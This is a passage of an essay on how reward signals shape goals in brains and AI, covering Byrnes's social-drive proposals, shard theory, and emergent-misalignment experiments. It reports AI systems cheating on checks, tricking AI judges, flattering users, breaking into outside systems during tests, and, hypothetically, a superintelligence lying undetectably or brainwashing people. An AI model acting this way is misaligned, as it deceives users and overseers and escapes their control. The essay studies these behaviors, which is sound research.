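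Research on brain cell types also supports the division into two subsystems. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, draw on atlases of the mouse brain that classify neurons by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons but largely repeat the same cell types. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko propose that a learning system grows by copying a standard unit, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs specialized cells.

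We would expect this pattern if the genome specifies many separate circuits in the deep regions, but it does not show that any of them produces sympathy or a desire for approval. The two-subsystem interpretation is also not independent support for Byrnes, since Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring it and for helping while they wrote.

They also cite experiments in which stimulating cells in these regions made rodents thirsty or itchy, and cases in which electrical stimulation made people feel despair or shame. So activity in the Steering Subsystem can cause feelings we think of as social. This doesn't solve the symbol grounding problem, which is how the right thought would trigger that activity in ordinary life.

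### Can the genome reach a learned concept?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome mostly cannot locate the concepts a person learns. Similarly, before training an AI, programmers cannot write code that will find its future concept of a tree, because they do not know where or how the network will store it. The genome can wire a detector for cute faces to the nerve cells of the eye, whose location is predictable, but Turner thinks it cannot build a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death, family or status.

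Turner doubts that the genome could find a concept by specifying where in the brain it forms. He argues that the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout, so a circuit that looked for the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it in them, and they would not come to care about others. He once gave an 8 percent chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

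Turner and Quintin Pope built shard theory on this view. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, where Turner was a postdoc, describes values as influences on decisions that are formed by rewards and activated by particular situations. For example, when someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Repeated experiences like this form a "shard" that favors friendship. The genome only has to supply the reward for smiles and the learning process.

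Shard theory draws heavily on Byrnes's work, as its originators acknowledge, and he agrees with much of it. Replying to *The heritability of human values*, a critique of the theory, he estimated that describing the innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions. But he was not sure he would have made Turner's argument the way Turner did. Byrnes's own theory includes an innate signal for "thinking of another person", which receives input from a learned predictor, and Turner considers something close to this implausible.

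The disagreement is about whether the genome must specify where the brain stores a concept. One reader of Turner's essay pointed out that the genome could instead store a few examples, and the brain could later find the neurons that respond to them most strongly. Similarly, in Byrnes's gosling, a detector supplies the examples and a predictor finds a pattern that fits them. Another reader argued that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates old fear circuits. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the same mechanism works for abstract concepts. That request is fair, and Byrnes's hypotheses do not yet provide the evidence.

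### Building social drives into an AGI

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes considers what would happen if programmers put Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into a brain-like AGI. He does not want to copy all human instincts, since an AGI would grow up without a human body or childhood and would not need traits such as teenage angst. He would leave out the two rewards directed at enemies if possible, though he worries that a system without spite might fail to simulate it in others.

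Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous. An AGI that wanted only to maximize people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or even replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure. In people, Approval Reward works against this by making them want to respect others' wishes and be proud of how they act. Byrnes thinks there is some intermediate strength at which sympathy would matter without overwhelming everything else, but nobody knows what that strength is.

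Another danger is a wrong "moral circle", the set of beings whose feelings count. An AGI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria if it drew the circle too narrowly, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it drew it too widely. Byrnes would use detectors for human faces and speech to direct its sympathy toward people. Animals would then benefit to the extent that people care about them.

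He is also unsure whether an AGI would keep to human norms once it held all the power, and he presents the question as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks approval keeps people honest because they might get caught. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught. A superintelligent system could find lies that nobody would ever detect, and if it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

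The optimist replies that people also want to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody can win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. Byrnes dislikes getting caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't mind, yet he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right. So he fears failing to be honest, because honesty is part of how he sees himself.

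The pessimist answers that such pride needs occasional contact with people who can object, and that isolation and unchecked power both corrupt. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power for 30 years and "stayed pretty sane and humble". The optimist also suggests that programmers might be able to adjust whatever makes the contact necessary. Lee is weak evidence because, as the optimist admits, his power was not absolute.

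Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they arise in the right way. An AGI could learn to value honesty because the people it admires approve of honest behavior. But "coming across as honest" earns the same approval and is probably easier to learn. Byrnes prefers to start from an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which he thinks can develop into pride in telling others the truth. He believes this happened to him, though he cannot yet fully explain how. He wants the resulting AGI to study the risks of superintelligence and advise people about them. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it is still his favorite, and he says the alternatives look worse.

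Unlike the gosling, such an AGI would also have to either keep updating its sense of good and bad from the original training signal or stop. If it keeps updating, new technology will eventually create situations in which that signal rewards the wrong thing. If it stops, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable, but if he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating, as people do.

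## Do trained AI systems generalize in the same way?

AI training could resemble either the evolution of innate drives or the learning within a lifetime that builds desires around those drives. If it resembles evolution, a model's goals could end up as far from the training objective as human desires are from having as many children as possible. If it resembles lifetime learning, with the reward function acting as the innate drives, then the better evidence is how individual people and animals generalize from what they found rewarding.

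Alexander relies on both comparisons. He treats evolution as the trainer when he discusses contraception, while most of his stories about fetishes concern one brain generalizing from inherited cues. Byrnes relies on the comparison with innate drives and has argued at length against the comparison with evolution.

### The dispute over evolution

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes breaks the evolution comparison into three claims. The first is that an automated search will find the AGI, as evolution found the human brain. The second is that the search will do the real design work, and the programmers won't understand the result. The third is that the AGI will be able to think without the search still running, just as people can answer a hard question without evolving further.

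Byrnes expected no more than two of these claims to hold. Engineers who wanted a wing-flapping machine studied how birds fly rather than breeding generations of machines. People also wrote every well-known learning algorithm by hand. Automated search is good at finding programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for anyone to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, takes a lot of compute to run and rests on a few simple principles.

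Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with the code that programmers write, a human lifetime of learning with training, and an adult with the trained system. In this analogy, the programmers take evolution's place. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that evolution was two steps away from human behavior, because it produced the drives and the drives shaped desires. AGI programmers would be only one step away, because they would write the reward function themselves. He thinks this is probably better, but one step is still a problem when nobody knows what reward function to write.

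Today's language models fit the evolution comparison better than the AGI Byrnes has in mind. People write the training code, but nobody designs what happens inside the trained network, and the network can answer questions without further training. Byrnes considered a version of this objection about GPT-3 in 2021, but set it aside because he did not think that kind of learning was enough for AGI. His argument is therefore weaker for anyone who thinks it might be.

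Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, rejects the evolution comparison for current systems too. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that modern life did not take trained human minds out of their training environment, because every brain starts learning afresh. An ancient hunter and a modern office worker are therefore two different "training runs", and people who use contraception grew up in a world that already had it.

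Pope also argues that brains learn much faster than evolution does, conservatively estimating that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years. Evolution adjusts the genes once per generation, and death erases most of what each individual learned. No sensible developer would train an AI that way. In an earlier post, he argued that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favor people who cared about it. A language model does encounter its developers' concepts, because people write about them.

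Pope concludes that human "misalignment" with evolution is no evidence about AI. One critic replied that the same standard would rule out most arguments from precedent, since the details always differ. Evolution still shows that selecting for a result need not produce something that wants it. But we can't infer from evolution how often this will happen in AI training, because the procedure is so different.

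This objection weakens Alexander's example of contraception more than his examples of fetishes. A fetish develops within one lifetime, as the brain learns from its own rewards, and Pope considers that kind of learning a much better guide than evolution to how goals relate to training. He once guessed that human learning should supply about 60 percent of our evidence and evolution about 4 percent, but later shifted much of the weight to experiments on AI systems.

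### Learning by imitation

Language models also learn in a way that neither comparison covers. Developers first train them on an enormous amount of human writing to predict the next piece of a text. The model then produces text by outputting its predictions. Byrnes describes this imitative learning as a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

Byrnes thinks that brains, unlike language models, don't turn predictions directly into behavior. When someone listens to a friend, their brain predicts the next sound, but that prediction doesn't make them say it. People do imitate each other, but he says they do it because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from innate rewards. A teenager who sees someone they admire skateboarding may take it up, but seeing someone they despise do it may put them off. A language model trained only on prediction copies both skateboarders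 equally well.

Byrnes attributes about 99 percent of a current model's competence to imitation. In a partly invented example, he supposes that a network with random settings has a 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> chance of producing a correct proof of a hard theorem. Prediction training raises this to 0.1 percent, training on human or AI approval to 1 percent, and training with automatic checks to 30 percent. On these numbers, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. But the later stages turn a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds, and they could change its goals a lot.

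In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes considers what this means for Approval Reward in three kinds of AGI:

- **Language models** copy people who have Approval Reward, so they behave to some extent as if they had it too. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists expect the resemblance to break down as models become more capable. Asked who is right, Byrnes answers, "Beats me."
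- **Reinforcement-learning agents**, including brain-like AGI, will have no Approval Reward unless programmers add it. Nobody yet knows how to do that.
- **Idealized utility maximizers**, which choose whatever best achieves a fixed goal, cannot easily contain it. They value wanting something only because wanting it helps them get it, whereas people also care what their wants would look like to those they admire.

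Byrnes illustrates the second case with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want someone to notice it following the rules, rather than to take pride in following them. It would then resemble the dog that stays off the sofa only when people are home.

Byrnes still doesn't expect language models to become AGI. He argues that they can't keep building on their own discoveries as a scientific community does, because what they learn during a conversation doesn't change the network. Current models haven't settled whether he is right, but by late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had long failed to prove. Even if Byrnes is right about AGI, language models already matter enough that we need to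 know how their goals generalize.

As developers use more reinforcement learning, AI systems become less purely imitative. Byrnes thinks that niceness in human writing usually isn't a cover for betrayal, so a model that copies it mostly stays nice. Training on human approval removes grumpy and incoherent answers but, as he objected to Alexander, it rewards good behavior whatever the motive. Training on success at difficult tasks then favors whatever works, including cheating. He concludes that people should worry more about deception as this last kind of training grows.

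In August 2026 he extended this into a scheme that matches each training signal with a typical kind of misbehavior.

| Training signal | Typical misbehavior | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human-written text | Any human vice, such as jealousy or spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot urging a journalist to leave his wife |
| Approval from people | Flattery | GPT-4o's excessive praise of users |
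| Passing an automatic check | Satisfying the check by any means, like a genie that takes wishes literally | Models breaking into outside computer systems during tests |
| Approval from another language model | Tricking the judge | Models making poor work look successful on hard tasks |

Byrnes warns that he isn't a heavy user of language models and relies on other people's reports. The categories also overlap, since flattery or tricks can fool both people and AI judges. One reader objected that imitation explains what kind of misbehavior the Bing chatbot showed, but not why it was so much worse than other models of its time. Still, the table helps with the comparison to innate drives because it shows that three of its four rows involve something like a reward function, while the first does not.

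Another difference is when learning stops. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning as it acts, so feedback would soon correct most of its wrong generalizations. The exceptions involve irreversible actions and experiences that the system deliberately avoids, as people avoid addictive drugs. Developers usually release a language model with its weights fixed. Until they retrain it, the model is more like a gosling after the critical period than a child who can get used to a new babysitter.

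### Narrow training with broad effects

In the best-known experiment on unexpected generalization in language models, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o, which already behaved well, and gave it a little extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model was then asked questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity. Betley's team named this effect emergent misalignment.

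The control experiment used the same insecure code, but the requests said it was for a computer security class. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that most of the broad misbehavior disappeared. The code itself therefore cannot explain the effect. The new requests changed the apparent intention of whoever wrote the code, since supplying flawed code for a class is helpful and slipping it to an unsuspecting user is not.

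The misbehavior appeared in 20 percent of answers to eight questions the researchers had selected, but in only 6 percent of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is also sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the apparent correction depended largely on the length of the answers.

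Even so, the effect is not limited to one model or one kind of data. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers. The comparison models showed almost no increase in misbehavior outside the subject of the training, so the effect depends on the content of the answers and not just on fine-tuning on a narrow subject.

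Training a model on harmless answers can also have broad effects. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in "Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors" that they had fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even when the subject was not birds.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested a similar effect with politics. They wrote 200 economics questions, with right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each, all in dry academic prose. GPT-4.1 models trained on the right-leaning answers moved to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and even on vacations and food. The left-leaning answers had the opposite effect. The models' answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing,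 barely changed. But training on the balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right, which shows that neutral data is hard to write.

When the researchers asked open questions about its views on various groups of people, the model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. Graham and colleagues say the model "infers a latent ideological identity" from the economics answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, however, the training raised the model's score for hard-left extremism from 0.11 to 0.31, as well as its score for hard-right extremism from 0.09 to 0.28. A consistent conservative identity would not explain the rise in hard-left extremism, so the training may also have made the model more likely to take extreme positions of any kind.

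Such effects are hard for people to foresee. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked them to predict a behavior that training on each would cause. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model scored 86 percent, so the data did contain clues. The problem also occurs outside experiments. Ye and colleagues note that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills and later found that the dataset had made the model more dishonest.

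### Why does the lesson spread?

A model trained to write insecure code could in principle learn to do only that. Domingues and colleagues say the reason it learns something broader "remains contested". Different researchers point to characters the model already knows, the intentions the data implies, or the training process.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes persona selection, the idea that a model learns to simulate many kinds of character while learning to predict human writing, and that later training picks out a helpful assistant. Insecure code is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character than of a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it makes the model act more like those characters. Those characters also have opinions about much more than code, which would explain why the model's behavior changes so broadly.

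Some evidence for this comes from inside the networks. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened patterns of internal activity associated with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially strengthening individual patterns in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

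Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment. On the "inference" account, the model uses the bad answers to update its representation of the speaker. On the "accumulation" account, training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behavior. To test these accounts, Nadaf identified, before any harmful training, a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect.

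This shows that the broad effect depends on something the model had already learned, as the inference account predicts. But the block also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior, so it does not show that the two can be separated. Nadaf's version of the computer-security control is another reason for caution, because it reversed Betley's pattern. The model trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while the one trained on code for a class did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. However, the first step of training did push the model toward misalignment slightly more when the code was not for a class. All of these results come from one fairly small model.

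A broad change may also be easier to learn than a narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues showing that a generally misaligned solution is more efficient and more stable than one confined to the training subject. Zhang's team varied how the speed of learning changed during training, hoping to find a model that learned risky financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful improvement. This supports Soligo's result, but they tried only one kind of training adjustment.

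Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a way to reduce the spread. They trained five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed a simple formula:

probit(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × probit(rate on the training subject)

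The probit converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and about 84 percent becomes 1. The constant α sets the starting level, and the slope β measures how quickly unsafe advice on the new subject increases as the model learns to give it on the training subject. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so unsafe advice on the two subjects tended to rise or fall together.

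Changing which part of the network could learn had a larger effect. A network processes text through a stack of layers. When the researchers updated only the first three layers, the slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Models trained in the later layers could still learn the medical behavior well, but less of it carried over to home repairs. Flattery spread almost completely to new subjects whichever layers were trained.

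The result also depends on the model's earlier training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes giving the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some became more misaligned, while others became slightly safer. The fostered rams and ewes likewise responded differently to the same later experience.

### Inferring a speaker or acquiring a taste

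In these experiments, as with fetishes, limited signals are consistent with several lessons, and the learner learns one that its trainer did not intend. A model trained on insecure code could learn a programming habit or a hostile character, much as a first crush on a cartoon mouse can generalize in two ways.

But the two kinds of learning generalize differently. In Alexander's account, a fetish attaches desire to something that accompanied or resembled the intended target, such as latex or a cartoon animal. The model trained on insecure code praised dictators, whose only obvious connection to a security flaw is that the same unpleasant character might favor both. If it had generalized the way a fetish does, we would expect it to prefer flawed programs, or perhaps other technical mistakes. Similarly, training on the bird names led to responses that reflected a whole historical period, not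 an unusual interest in birds.

A closer human comparison is an actor who receives a few lines of a script and has to work out the rest of the character. An actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and these experiments similarly measure a model's behavior, not whether it has desires. The model's character may also be inconsistent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that persona selection does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character can explain everything the model does.

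Fetishes are a better comparison for the stages of training that use rewards. If developers reward a model whenever its program passes an automatic test, passing the test is a proxy for the program working, and the model may learn to pursue the proxy. This is much closer to a sexual drive that comes to target smooth skin and then responds to latex. But developers often train the same model on human text, approval and automatic tests, so when it cheats, we can't tell from the cheating alone whether it is pursuing a proxy that earned rewards or acting like a person who cheats.
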